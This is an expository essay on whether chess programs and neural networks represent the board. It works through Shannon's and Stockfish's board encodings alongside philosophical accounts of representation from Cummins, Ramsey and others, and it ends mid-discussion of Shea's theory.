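# Do game-playing programs represent the board? Models, stored states and what neural networks hold

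## How a chess program stores and uses a position

While a chess program plays, it keeps a record in memory of where the pieces stand, and it changes that record repeatedly to try out moves before choosing one. Programmers call the record a "board representation" without making a philosophical claim. Philosophers have asked whether the name is accurate. In their sense, a representation is a state that is about something and can be right or wrong about it, as a map can be wrong about a coastline. Some hold that the record meets this standard because of its function in the program. Others also require it to share the structure of the game and stand in for the game as a working model. Still others think that the machine contains only electrical states, which people interpret as a chessboard, or that talk of representation is just a good way to explain what the machine does. The same question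 now arises for neural networks, since researchers have found what looks like a board inside some networks that nobody programmed with one. The chess program is the easier case because anyone can inspect every part of it.

### From the board to numbers

Chess programs have stored the board since the earliest designs. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, traces the idea of a chess-playing computer to the mathematician Alan Turing in 1946. Turing later wrote out a program on paper, since no machine yet existed that could run it. Claude Shannon, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the first article on the subject. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he treated the problem as one of turning chess into numbers and operations on numbers, starting with the board.

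A square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of White piece or six kinds of Black piece. Shannon gave each of these thirteen conditions a whole number from −6 to +6. Zero stands for an empty square, 1 to 6 for a White pawn, knight, bishop, rook, queen and king, and −1 to −6 for the same pieces in Black. The numbers for all 64 squares, listed in a fixed order, record the board. Programmers call such a list an array. At the start of a game, Shannon's array begins 4, 2, 3, 5, 6, 3, 2, 4, which is White's back rank from rook to rook. Thirteen conditions fit into four bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1), so the 64 squares need 256 bits of memory.

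Modern engines mostly rely on bitboards. A bitboard is a row of 64 bits, one per square, that records one yes-or-no fact about every square, such as whether a White piece stands there. Stockfish, a free, open-source engine, keeps a bitboard for each colour and each kind of piece, along with an ordinary array of 64 entries. Storing the position both ways makes the program faster. The array gives the occupant of any one square in a single step, while bitboards let the processor work on whole sets of squares using intersection, union and complement, which the Chessprogramming wiki's *General Setwise Operations* describes. To find the White rooks, the program intersects the White bitboard with the rook bitboard.

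The 64 bits can also be read as a whole number. One numbering of the squares runs along the bottom rank from a1 = 0 to h1 = 7, continues with a2 = 8, and ends at h8 = 63. A piece on square *n* then adds 2ⁿ to that number. If White has pieces only on a1 and e1, the White bitboard is 2⁰ + 2⁴ = 1 + 16 = 17.

This numbering is a convention. The usual rule, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Square Mapping Considerations*, is eight times the rank plus the file, counting both from zero. Another common rule swaps rank and file, and a program could play the same chess under either, as long as all its routines used the same one. Nothing in the bits marks them as a board either. A tutorial on the chess site Lichess points out that a program must specify whether to treat a string of ones and zeros as a number, as text or as something else, and philosophers disagree about what makes one reading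 of a number like 17 the correct one.

### What the squares leave out

Two games can have every piece on the same squares and still be in different positions, so Shannon added other information to the placement of the pieces. The program must record whose turn it is. It must also record whether the kings and rooks have moved, because castling (a joint move of king and rook) is legal only if neither piece has moved before. It must store the last move, because a pawn that has just advanced two squares can be taken by a special capture, called en passant, only on the next turn. Finally, it must count the moves since the last capture or pawn move, because a player can claim a draw after fifty of them.

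Shannon left out one rule for simplicity, the draw that follows when the same position occurs three times. To apply it, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess Position* notes, a program needs the moves themselves, at least back to the last irreversible one. Stockfish creates a small extra record at each move, which holds the castling rights, the en passant square, the fifty-move count and a link to the previous record. The record also holds a key, a single number that the program computes from the whole position by combining random numbers, one for each piece on each square and a few more for the turn, castling and en passant. To detect a repetition, the program follows the links back and looks for an equal key. A good part of what a chess program stores therefore concerns the history of the game, which the current arrangement of pieces does not show.

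### One move, step by step

In this example position, White has a king on e1 and a rook on a1, neither of which has moved. Black has only a king, on e8, and it is White's turn. The White bitboard is 17.

The move generator is the part of the program that lists the available moves. Shannon's version checks one square at a time. For a bishop, it reads the next square on the diagonal. If the square is empty, it lists the move and continues; if an enemy piece is there, it lists the capture and stops; if a friendly piece is there, it stops. A generator that uses bitboards gets the same result with sets of squares. For the rook on a1, it first forms the set of squares up to and including the first piece in each direction, which gives eleven squares, a2 to a8 and b1 to e1. It then reads the stored number 17, which marks White's pieces, flips every bit to get the squares without a White piece, and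 keeps the squares that are in both sets. This removes e1 and leaves ten rook moves, including a4. If the stored number were 1, with the bit for e1 missing, the generator would list a move in which the rook captures its own king.

Stockfish reads the same number in another routine, which checks one proposed move at a time. The routine takes the overlap of the White bitboard with the bit for the destination. For a move to e1, the overlap of 17 and 16 is 16, which is not zero, so the routine rejects the move. For a move to a4, the overlap is zero, so the routine goes on to test whether a rook can get there.

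To make the move, Stockfish combines the bits for a1 and a4 into one pattern and uses it to flip both bits in the White bitboard. Bit 0 changes from 1 to 0, and bit 24 changes from 0 to 1. Bit 24 contributes 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, and the king on e1 still contributes 16, so the number is now 16,777,232. Stockfish makes the same two flips in the rook bitboard and the bitboard of all pieces, and updates the rest of the record to match.

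| Part of the record | Before the rook moves | After the rook moves |
|---|---|---|
| White bitboard | 17 | 16,777,232 |
| Array entry for a1, in Shannon's code | 4 | 0 |
| Array entry for a4, in Shannon's code | 0 | 4 |
| Side to move | White | Black |
| White's right to castle with this rook | yes | no |

Now it is Black's turn, and the routines that read the White bitboard get 16,777,232. One of them checks whether White attacks a square the Black king might move to. It finds the rook on a4 and the king on e1, works out which squares they attack, and removes any king move onto those squares. In this position, there are no such moves to remove.

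To unmake the move, Stockfish puts the rook back, restores any captured piece, and returns to the earlier extra record, so the position is exactly what it was. If a player instead moved the rook back on a later turn, the White bitboard would again be 17, but the right to castle would be permanently lost.

### Trying out moves

A program takes moves back because most of the moves it makes are trials. From the current position it makes a move, then a reply, then a reply to the reply, and the positions that it reaches form a branching structure, the search tree. It cannot follow the branches to the end of the game. Shannon put the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30, so that one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of forty moves gives about 10¹²⁰. The search has to stop somewhere, and where it stops the program applies an evaluation function,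 a formula that gives a position a score. Shannon's illustration works out a total *T* for each side and subtracts Black's from White's:

$$f(P) = T_{\text{White}} - T_{\text{Black}}$$

A side's total includes 200 points for its king, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn. Doubled, backward and isolated pawns are weaknesses, so each subtracts half a point. Each legal move available to the side adds a tenth of a point for mobility. Shannon allowed for further terms.

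In the example, with the rook on a4, White has 14 rook moves and 5 king moves, and Black's king has 5. The kings' values cancel, the rook is worth 5, and mobility adds 0.1 × (19 − 5) = 1.4, so the score is 6.4. If the rook goes to a7 instead, White again has 19 moves, but the rook controls the seventh rank and leaves the Black king only two, so the score is 5 + 0.1 × (19 − 2) = 6.7. A program that looked one move ahead with this formula would prefer a7 to a4. It would have held the number 16,777,232 in memory briefly and used it to make the choice, even though the rook never went to a4.

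A deeper search must account for the opponent's replies. Shannon assumed that Black picks the reply that is worst for White, so White should pick the move whose worst outcome is best, a procedure called minimax. In symbols, White chooses the move *Mᵢ* that maximises the minimum of *f(MᵢⱼMᵢP)* over Black's replies *Mᵢⱼ*. In Shannon's example, White has three moves with worst outcomes of +1, −7 and −6, and so plays the one that guarantees at least +1. Current engines use a refinement called alpha-beta search, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware.

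The program can't take into account anything its evaluation misses at the point where the search stops. Berliner (1974) wrote in *Chess as Problem Solving* that for such a program "reality exists in terms of the output of the static evaluation function". Suppose the search ends just after White's queen has taken Black's queen. White is a queen ahead by material count, although Black is about to recapture. Shannon had seen this problem and wanted to evaluate only quiet positions, with no exchange in progress.

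The record of the current position thus looks like the records made during a search, but only the first describes the actual game. The program changes that record only when someone makes a move in the game, whereas it makes and discards search records by the million. Shannon's design would have held three positions in memory at once during a search: the one at the start, the next to last, and the one under evaluation. Stockfish instead makes and unmakes moves on a single board, and its source code disables copying of the board object. The same 64 bits of memory therefore hold the actual arrangement of White's pieces at one moment and a possible arrangement at the next.

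The program stores the game's current position and the positions it searches in the same form, but it treats them differently because it keeps count of how many moves deep it is in the search. If a position repeats one that first arose within the search, Stockfish scores it as a draw at once. If the earlier occurrence was in the actual game, Stockfish requires a second earlier occurrence. Stockfish can also try a "null move", which passes the turn to the other side without moving a piece. The rules of chess forbid this, so some of the positions it searches are not part of any legal continuation of the game.

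### Evaluation by neural network

Stockfish no longer uses handwritten formulas like Shannon's. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes how the engine gained a neural network that scores positions for the same kind of search. Version 16.1 dropped the handwritten evaluation, and Stockfish 19, released in 2026, still uses a network.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic in which most of the numbers are set by training rather than by a programmer. The input is a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as turning negative numbers into zero. The result is the unit's activation. The activations of one layer are the input to the next, and the last layer produces the answer, in this case a score. During training, a procedure compares the network's answers with the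 desired ones and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Stockfish's first network learned this way from the scores of millions of positions. After training, only the activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay fixed.

Stockfish's network takes its input from the stored board. When the rook moves from a1 to a4, the program recalculates only the part of the network that the change affects. AlphaZero's network (Silver et al., 2017) also receives the board position as input, and it returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. In both cases, a programmer decided in advance how to represent the board. If a network receives only a list of moves, any record of the position would have to form in its activations.

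### Ready answers

Chess programs also store the results of earlier searches in a transposition table, each under the key of the position searched. If a different order of moves leads to the same position, the program can reuse the stored result instead of searching again.

An opening book stores standard sequences of first moves. Shannon suggested storing a few hundred. The machine would follow one until the opponent departed from it or the sequence ran out.

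An endgame tablebase stores the outcome under perfect play for every position with few pieces. It may also store a distance, such as the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move on the way to that outcome.

Shannon considered a "dictionary" that paired every possible position with the correct move, but dismissed it because there are about 10⁴³ positions. Philosophers still use the idea to examine what a model has that a list of answers lacks.

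### Stored state, vehicle, content and consumer

A *stored state* is any lasting physical condition of a machine that earlier events caused and that can affect later ones. The electrical charges that make up the 17 are a stored state. Both sides of the dispute accept this, but it doesn't settle whether the state is about anything.

If the White bitboard is about something, it has a vehicle and a content. The *vehicle* is the physical item that does the representing, here the pattern of 64 bits. The *content* is what is represented, here that White has pieces on a1 and e1 and nowhere else. One content can have several vehicles. Shannon's array records a White rook on a1 as a 4 in its first place, and Stockfish records it as a 1 at bit 0 in both the White bitboard and the rook bitboard. A *consumer* is a part of the system that reads a stored state and acts on it. The move generator and the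 routine that looks for attacked squares are both consumers of the White bitboard.

If a record has content, it can be wrong. Suppose White's rook has moved to a4, but the program never received the message and still has 17 in its record of the current position. We would naturally call that record wrong. Stockfish has checks for faulty records. In full, they test, among other things, that each side has exactly one king, that no pawn stands on the first or last rank, and that the different encodings agree on the number of pieces. The record with 17 passes all of them because it describes a valid position, though not the one in the game.

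In the reverse case, the rook is still on a1, but the program, in the middle of a search, has 16,777,232 in memory. The mismatch between the bits and the board is just as large, yet nobody would call it a mistake. Anyone who thinks that the stored board represents the game has to explain why only the first mismatch is an error, and an obvious place to look is how the program uses the two records.

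## The view that the stored board represents because of its job

Robert Cummins, a philosopher of mind and cognitive science, gives perhaps the plainest argument that a chess program represents the board. On his account, the record in memory has the job of supplying the rest of the program with one particular position, and it is wrong if it supplies a different one. This explains why only one of the two mismatches is an error. The program used the outdated 17 as the current position, but it used 16,777,232 only as a position that might arise. Cummins developed this account by asking in 1986 which facts about chess a program represents and which it merely acts on, and in 1996 what makes a stored position a mistake.

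### The program that brought its queen out early

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) starts from a story told by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This is usually poor play, because weaker pieces can attack the queen and force it to keep moving. The designer found that opponents could usually chase the rival program's queen around the board. Yet that program contained no statement that the queen should come out early. Dennett accepts such descriptions because they predict behaviour. Cummins wanted to know what in the machine, if anything, made this one true.

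Programmers can easily write a program like this by accident. Shannon's evaluation formula adds a tenth of a point for each available move and has no term for when to move the queen. Suppose each side has opened by advancing its king's pawn two squares, and White looks one move ahead. The standard knight move to f3 leaves White with 27 moves and Black with 29, so the mobility term is −0.2. A queen move to h5 leaves White with 39 moves and Black with 26, so the term is 1.3. The rest of the formula scores the two positions equally, so the program rates the queen move a point and a half higher.

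Cummins sets one version of the story aside as boring. In it, a program has a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. If those circumstances arise early, the running program constructs the goal of bringing out the queen, even though there is no reference to queens in its text. The machine does represent this goal, because Cummins counts what the machine constructs or stores while it runs. In the interesting version, the machine never constructs such a goal. It may still contain what he calls inexplicit information, which is not the content of any symbol in the machine. He allows that this information can be false.

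Some inexplicit information depends on the order in which a program does things. Cummins calls this information *control-implicit*. He imagines a program that diagnoses faulty circuits and checks the capacitors only after confirming that the power supply works. When it reaches the capacitor check, it has the information that the power supply works, though nothing in memory may record this. A chess program might likewise consider its lowest-rated pieces first and turn to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move. If its test for an acceptable move rewards aggression, which suits the later stages of a game, few opening moves will pass and the program will turn to the queen too soon.

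Other information is *domain-implicit*, meaning it depends on the program's surroundings as well as on the program. Cummins compares it to directions to his house that give only left and right turns and houses to count. Nobody could work out where the house is without following them, on foot or on a map. In chess, the surroundings include the opponent. A program may have weak tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents may respond in ways that leave the queen as the only piece able to protect its knights. The queen then comes out early in game after game. Neither the program nor its programmer has that goal, which Cummins attributes to the opponent.

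### Representing a rule and executing it

The queen rule might also be in the program. Suppose the program, which Cummins calls CHESS, has an instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. The programmer presumably believed this was good advice. Cummins denies that CHESS believes it, because CHESS executes the rule without representing it. He thinks the instruction gives CHESS a disposition like that of a rubber band, which stretches when someone pulls it but does not represent a rule about stretching.

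A program can also represent a rule. Cummins imagines a repair program with a rule to check whether an appliance is plugged in if it doesn't start. If the rule is an entry in memory, the program can look it up, reason from it and perhaps revise it. If the rule is one of the program's instructions, the program just checks the plug whenever an appliance doesn't start. The behaviour may be the same, but in the second case the program can't access the rule as information.

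One might object that a computer stores its programs too, so the queen rule is in memory. Cummins replies that the interpreter, not CHESS, reads the stored program. The interpreter is a separate piece of software that carries out the program's instructions, so it is the stored program's consumer in the sense used earlier. If engineers built CHESS directly into hardware, it would play the same way without a stored copy of the rule.

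Cummins treats the current position differently. He gives CHESS another instruction, to update the current position if the opponent has moved. CHESS does not represent this instruction either, but in carrying it out, the program creates a record of the position and stores it for later use. Similarly, Stockfish has no entry in its memory stating that a piece may not capture a friendly piece. It follows that rule just by executing its instructions, but those instructions do look up the number 17.

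This is a good reason to treat the position and the rule differently, but it doesn't show that the stored position is about the game, because a program can look up a number that is about nothing. Cummins mostly assumes in his 1986 paper that the record represents the position, and he tries to explain how in his later book.

### The stalemate error

In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) works out what an error is before asking what gives a representation its content, because he thinks theories of representation usually fail to account for error. One simple theory, for example, holds that a mental state represents whatever causes it. If a horse causes the state that cows normally cause, the theory seems to imply that the state represents "cow or horse", and so was not mistaken about the horse.

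His example is a chess machine that stores positions in a matrix, POS(row, column). Capital letters stand for White's pieces and small letters for Black's. The machine is playing White in an endgame, and the current position, P1, has four entries:

- POS(1,7) = k, the Black king on g8
- POS(2,6) = B, a White bishop on f7
- POS(3,5) = KN, a White knight on e6
- POS(3,7) = K, the White king on g6

Every other entry is 0. A routine called LOOK-AHEAD predicts that the Black king will move to h8, in the corner. White must then avoid stalemate, because White's pieces cover every square next to the corner. If they still do after White's next move, and the Black king is not in check, Black will have no legal move and the game will be a draw.

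To avoid this, LOOK-AHEAD considers moving the White king to f5, which lets the Black king move to h7. (This move is K-KB5 in the book's text and K-KB4 in its figure, probably because the square is on the fifth rank from White's side but in row 4 of the matrix.) The routine then predicts that the Black king will go to h7. Cummins calls these three moves M, and the position after them P2.

To judge the line, LOOK-AHEAD needs a record of P2. Because of some fault, it instead builds a record of P3, a stalemate, and so rejects the king move to f5, which would have avoided the draw. The example is slightly imprecise, since M ends with a move by Black, so White would move next, and the Black king can be stalemated only on Black's turn. But the matrix has no entry for whose turn it is, and the argument does not depend on one.

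Cummins uses the example to separate a record's content, here P3, from its *target*, which is what the record is meant to represent on a given occasion, here P2. An *error* occurs when the target does not fit the content, which is possible only if the two are independent. If a record's content determined its target, the matrix would be a correct record of P3, and LOOK-AHEAD would have made no mistake.

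These definitions also settle the cases from the rook example.

| Record | Target | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17, after the program missed the rook's move | The current position, with the rook on a4 | Rook on a1 | Error |
| 16,777,232, during the search | The position after the rook goes to a4 | Rook on a4 | Correct |
| LOOK-AHEAD's matrix | P2 | P3 | Error |
| The same matrix, stored as the current position when the game has reached P3 | P3 | P3 | Correct |

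A stored board can be an error in this sense even if it accurately describes the actual board. If LOOK-AHEAD had built a copy of P1 when it needed P2, the copy would have matched the game exactly but been useless for judging the line. LOOK-AHEAD needs a record of a position that may never occur, and that record can still be correct.

### Where the target comes from

A program might have a variable, a named place in memory, called CURRENT_POSITION. The program's other routines will use whatever record is stored there as the current position, even if the record is wrong. Cummins says that we name variables after their targets. He uses the term *intender* for a mechanism whose function is to represent a certain thing, such as the one that builds records and stores them under this variable. This intender determines that the target is the current position, but which position that is depends on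 the game.

Stockfish is less straightforward because it uses the same board for the actual position and the positions it searches, so the place in memory cannot determine the target by itself. Cummins's account can handle this because it assigns a target to each use of a record rather than to the record itself. He also allows one intender to work inside another. In his example, the variable POSITION_AFTER_M depends on another variable, M, which holds whichever sequence of moves the program is considering. Each new sequence gives the program a new target. In Stockfish, the moves made so far in the search serve as M.

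For Cummins, the target depends on how the system is designed, specifically on what its other parts treat a record from a given intender as. He rejects the simpler definition, that the target is whatever the program needs to represent to succeed, because a program can succeed through a mistake. If LOOK-AHEAD's false stalemate led the machine to choose an even better move, the record would still be wrong.

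*More about Error*, the book's third chapter, separates accuracy from usefulness for the same reason. A field mouse may be better off with a fast detector that often mistakes crows for hawks than with a slower, more accurate one, but taking a crow for a hawk is still an error. The chapter also describes *forced errors*, which happen when a system's way of representing things cannot express the target. A matrix that records only where the pieces are cannot show whether White may still castle, so a program that relied on it alone could not record some positions correctly. LOOK-AHEAD's error was not forced, since the matrix could have held P2.

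Some theories hold that a record's job determines its content as well as its target. Cummins objects that if the matrix meant whatever the program used it for, then using it for P2 would make it mean P2, and the error would again disappear. Defenders reply that only correct uses determine content, and they try to say which uses are correct without mentioning meaning. Cummins argues that these theories still confuse accuracy with usefulness.

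Cummins's own answer is that a record represents whatever shares its structure. Critics have found this the weaker half of his account. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, objects that on a suitable reading the same structure could represent any chess position. *The scientific use of 'representation' and 'function'* accepts that use does not determine content but calls an objection to Cummins's alternative fatal. These criticisms concern content, so his explanation of targets could survive them if someone found a better account of what the matrix describes.

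### Whether the job is really the programmer's

Another worry about the word "function" is that a program's purposes seem to be those of its programmer, who chose the name CURRENT_POSITION. If so, the record has a target only because a person intended it to have one.

The variable's name makes no difference. If a programmer changed CURRENT_POSITION to X17 throughout the code, the program would play exactly as before, because one routine would still write to that variable after each move and others would still read it to choose the next. Cummins also points out that "intend" is a technical term in his theory, and an intender doesn't form an intention. When Cummins writes that a system "expects" to find a certain position in a variable, he means only that its design relies on finding it there.

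However, "design" can refer either to what the code computes or to what it is for. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, illustrates this with a program she wrote to average five grades (67, 98, 87, 56 and 71). Because of a faulty loop condition, the program counted six grades, so it divided the total of 379 by 6 and gave the average as 63.2 instead of 75.8. If the function of the variable Average is what the code computes, then its function is to hold the sum divided by six, and it did so without error. There was an error if its function is what the variable is for, but that purpose seems to have been Johnson's own. The same choice arises for LOOK-AHEAD, since whatever fault produced the wrong matrix may be as much a part of the code as everything else.

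Cummins gives a fuller answer later in the book, in a passage that Johnson quotes. On his account, a mechanism has the function of representing a certain target if how well its records fit that target explains what the mechanism contributes to the whole system. He imagines a traveller using a map that is perfectly accurate for a slightly different place. To explain which turns go right and which go wrong, one has to compare the map with the place where the traveller is. That place is the target, even though the map fits the other one better.

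The test works well for chess. Suppose a program always leaves one of its rooks out of its record. The code then computes a position without that rook, so the code alone gives no reason to call the record wrong. But the program will miss good moves and evaluate exchanges incorrectly, and we can explain these failures only by comparing the record with the position in the game. This comparison doesn't require knowing what the programmer intended.

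This fits Cummins's general view of functions. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* describes him as holding that functional analysis mainly aims to explain what a system can do now by what its parts can do, not how the parts came to be there. On this view, the record's function depends on what it does in the machine, and a programmer's plans are part of the record's history.

But we still have to decide which of the system's abilities to explain. The test picks out the current position only if we already treat the machine as playing chess, well or badly. Johnson argues that Cummins never fully explains what counts as a benefit to the system. For an animal, evolution offers an answer, and Millikan reads Cummins as proposing to explain "intended" through theories of what a mechanism was selected to do. A chess program has no such history, unless we count programmers keeping the versions that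 win, so the standard of good play seems to come from people.

This is a more serious problem for Cummins's theory of mind than for his claim about chess programs. He wants representation to explain thought, so defining representation in terms of anyone's thoughts would be circular. A chess program's record can have a real function even if people gave it that function. Engineers decide what a fuel gauge is for, but once installed, it can be wrong about the fuel whatever anyone thinks. The record can be wrong about the game in the same way, and that is enough to make it a representation in the philosophers' sense. This leaves open whether its meaning is only borrowed from people.

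### When a representation is a belief

The designer in Dennett's story said that the program *thinks* it should bring its queen out, which is a stronger claim than that it represents something. Cummins says that to know or believe something, a system must also be able to use the representation as a premise in its reasoning and assess it against evidence. He claims only that these conditions are necessary.

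If CHESS merely executes the queen rule, it has no representation of the rule to use or assess, so the rule fails the 1986 conditions for belief. The record of the current position comes closer to meeting them. The move generator, the test for attacked squares and the evaluation all work from the record, which is at least close to using it as a premise. Cummins says that the record is open to evidence if CHESS is a program that learns. Stockfish, however, checks its record only for internal faults and simply replaces it when it receives a new move. It does not weigh evidence for one position against evidence for another. By the 1986 conditions, Stockfish represents the current position but probably doesn't have a belief about it.

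Cummins is more generous in the 1996 book, where he says that the chess machine believes that the position after M is P3. The machine doesn't need a statement of this in its memory. The matrix lists only the pieces and their squares, and the machine uses it as the position after M. Cummins calls the combination of a representation with a target an *application*, and says that a belief is an application that plays a certain role in the system. On this account, if LOOK-AHEAD discovered its mistake, it would correct itself by no longer using the matrix as the position after M. The matrix would still be an accurate record of P3, and the machine might need it later in the search.

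## The view that a model must share the game's structure and stand in for it

Some philosophers reserve the word "representation" for a *model*, an internal structure that corresponds to some part of the world and that a system uses in place of that part. They think that having a function, and being able to fail at it, is not enough. The metal strip in a thermostat has a function, and the house stays cold if the strip bends too little, yet few people would call it a picture of the room. A chess program is one of the clearest cases of a system that uses a model, mainly because of the way it searches.

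### Craik's small-scale models

The idea goes back to the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik, who published *The Nature of Explanation* in 1943, seven years before Shannon's article on chess. Craik proposed that an animal may carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions. It could then try several actions on the model, pick the best, and prepare for situations before they arose. He used "model" to mean a physical system that works in the same way as the thing modelled in the respects that matter, even if the two look different. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of wheels and pulleys that calculates the height of the tide in advance.

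Craik divided the use of a model into three steps. A thinker translates outside events into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into events. A chess program follows very similar steps when it records the rook on a1 as a bit, flips bits to reach other positions, and turns the change it selects back into a move on the board.

Craik offered a hypothesis about brains. He left open how to tell a model from any other useful part of a mechanism, and later philosophers have worked mostly on that question.

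### Ramsey's test

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, argues that cognitive scientists apply the word "representation" to almost any internal state that affects behaviour. His opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, compares them to a biologist who claims that an organ contains a pump but, when asked how it pumps, says only that it absorbs a chemical, as a sponge would. Ramsey argues that anyone who calls a state a representation should likewise be able to explain what it does in the system that makes it one, beyond causing other things to happen. He calls this the *job description challenge*.

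Explaining where a state gets its content does not meet the challenge. A compass needle carries information about north because its position depends on magnetic north. Someone could fully understand that dependence without knowing that people use compasses to find their way, but this use makes the needle a representation. Nobody inside a machine reads its states, so a theory has to describe how they are used without assuming a small internal reader who understands what they mean.

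It is also easy to describe a use so loosely that everything qualifies as a representation. The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed that X designates Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as input and then behaves in a way that depends on Y. Ramsey objects that by this definition a cold beer would designate his dinner, because his digestion sometimes takes a beer as input and what it does next depends on what he has eaten.

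Ramsey offers no better definition of representation, because he thinks our ordinary notion of it is a cluster of loosely related ideas. He asks instead whether a state, once we see how it works, does anything we would naturally recognise as representing. He admits that this is a judgement call.

### States that only respond

*Receptors* are the states that most clearly fail Ramsey's test. They respond reliably to some condition and then affect something else. A thermostat, for example, has a strip made of two metals that expand by different amounts. As the room cools, the strip bends until it closes a circuit and turns on the furnace.

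The best-known defence of receptors as representations comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, gives a version of his definition. Leaving out a refinement, a state *V* indicates a condition *T* if *V* makes *T* more likely:

$$P(T \mid V) > P(T)$$

Dretske adds that the state must be part of the system because it indicates *T*. The strip satisfies both requirements, but Facchin points out that a gun's firing pin does too. If the pin is touching the cartridge, someone has probably pulled the trigger, and gunmakers put the pin there because of that connection. The pin, like the strip, just passes an effect along, and surely nobody thinks that a gun represents its own trigger.

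Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, is more contentious. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a weight. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. In 1995 the philosopher Timothy van Gelder used the governor as an example of control without representation. William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms stands in for the engine's speed, since the valve responds to the speed only through the angle. This reply is too weak by Ramsey's test, because every link in a causal chain connects what comes before it with what comes after.

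Ramsey contrasts two driverless cars on an S-shaped track. One steers with rods. When the wall pushes a rod inwards, the steering wheel turns away from the wall. The other car carries a groove cut to the shape of the track. A rudder moves along the groove as the car advances, and its direction sets that of the front wheels. Both cars get through, but the second uses its groove in place of the track, so it would steer the same course if someone took the walls away.

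The philosopher Mark Sprevak describes Ramsey's argument against receptors as a substitution. Ramsey thinks most of cognitive science can go on as before if we replace "representation" with "causal relay" or "disposition". But the substitution loses something in a chess program, because a list of every bit that flips would predict the program's moves without explaining why they are good. A thermostat keeps the house warm because its strip is in contact with the air, but a chess program has no contact with positions that have not occurred. Its success depends on a match between those positions and the records it makes during the search.

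By contrast, when the program updates its record after an opponent's move, the record works much like a receptor. If the program did nothing else with the record, then on the stricter view there would be little reason to call it a model.

Ramsey also accepts a second kind of representation in programs like this one. He notes in *Representation in classical computational theories* that computers convert representations of chess pieces, not the actual pieces. If a part of the program has the task of turning positions into lists of moves, its input must stand for a position and its output for moves. Morgan (2013) is unconvinced. He argues in *Representations gone mental* that the point of breaking a task into simpler ones is that the parts no longer have to deal with the subject of the whole. For example, the operation that finds the overlap of 17 and 16 would work the same way if the numbers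 had nothing to do with chess. This objection makes the case for a model more important, because that case does not depend on what each routine's inputs and outputs stand for.

### Stating the match exactly

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, takes his definition of structural correspondence from Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. It requires that at least some parts of the vehicle map one-to-one onto parts of the thing represented, and that some relations among those parts of the vehicle map one-to-one onto relations among their counterparts. Whenever one of these relations holds in the vehicle, the corresponding relation must hold in the thing represented. On a weather map, the spacing of the lines corresponds to differences in air pressure. The correspondence can be partial, and the vehicle need not be made of the same material as the thing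 it represents.

In chess, the relation that matters most is the one between a position and the positions that a single move can produce. Let *s* be a position, *h*(*s*) the program's record of it, and *f* the routine that changes a record to make a move *m*. The record corresponds to the game in this respect if, for every legal move *m*,

$$f(h(s), m) = h(s \text{ after } m)$$

In words, updating the record gives the same result as playing the move on a real board and recording the new position from scratch.

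The rook move from a1 to a4 provides a simple test. The program's update, as before, changes the White bitboard from 17 to 16,777,232. Playing the move on a board leaves White with pieces on a4 and e1, which are squares 24 and 4, so the new bitboard should be 2²⁴ + 2⁴ = 16,777,232, which matches the program's result. The two must also agree on the rest of the record, so both have to end with Black to move and White no longer having the right to castle with that rook.

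If the equation holds for single moves, it also holds for sequences of moves, because each correct record is the starting point for the next. A program can therefore search many moves deep and still reach records of positions that the rules allow.

The equation also distinguishes an incorrect update from one that never ran. When Cummins's LOOK-AHEAD routine built a record of the wrong position, its update broke the equation. When a program receives no input showing that the rook has moved, its update may be correct but has not been triggered.

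The equation is not sufficient by itself, though. Imagine a program that stores 0 for every position and leaves it at 0 after every move. Both sides of the equation are then always 0, so it holds, and the program knows nothing about the game. A useful record must also allow the program to work out which moves are legal. Writing *G* for the move generator and *L*(*s*) for the set of legal moves in *s*, we need

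$$G(h(s)) = L(s)$$

The constant 0 fails this condition, because different positions have different legal moves.

A record of only where the pieces stand also fails this requirement. Suppose the rook goes to a4 and later returns to a1, while the Black king leaves e8 and comes back. The record would update correctly at every move and end up the same as it started, but White can no longer castle. To get the legal moves right, the record has to include some of the game's history.

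Even with both conditions, a critic can object that anyone who may choose *h* freely can find a mapping for a great many physical systems.

### Correspondences that the program exploits

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) deals with this by considering only the correspondences a system uses. On his account, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relation among its internal states, and the matching relation in the world must matter to the system's task. One of his examples is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain with cells that become active when the rat is at particular places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. This pattern corresponds to the layout of the rat's surroundings, but for Shea the correspondence counts only if the rat's brain uses it, for instance to choose a route.

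A chess program has correspondences of both kinds. Under the usual numbering of the squares, a step up the board adds 8, so the squares from a1 to a4 are 0, 8, 16 and 24. A simple move generator finds the squares ahead of a rook by adding 8 repeatedly. The arithmetic relation affects what the program does, and the spatial relation matters to the game. The numbering is misleading at the edges, because h1 is 7 and a2 is 8 although they are on opposite sides of the board. A generator that moved a king sideways by adding 1 would let it step from h1 to a2, so programmers include a check to prevent this. They need the check only because the program relies on the numbering everywhere else.

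If two bitboards each record a single piece, the one that is the larger number always has its piece on the later-numbered square. This correspondence is real, but a chess program has no reason to compare bitboards by size, so Shea's requirement excludes it.

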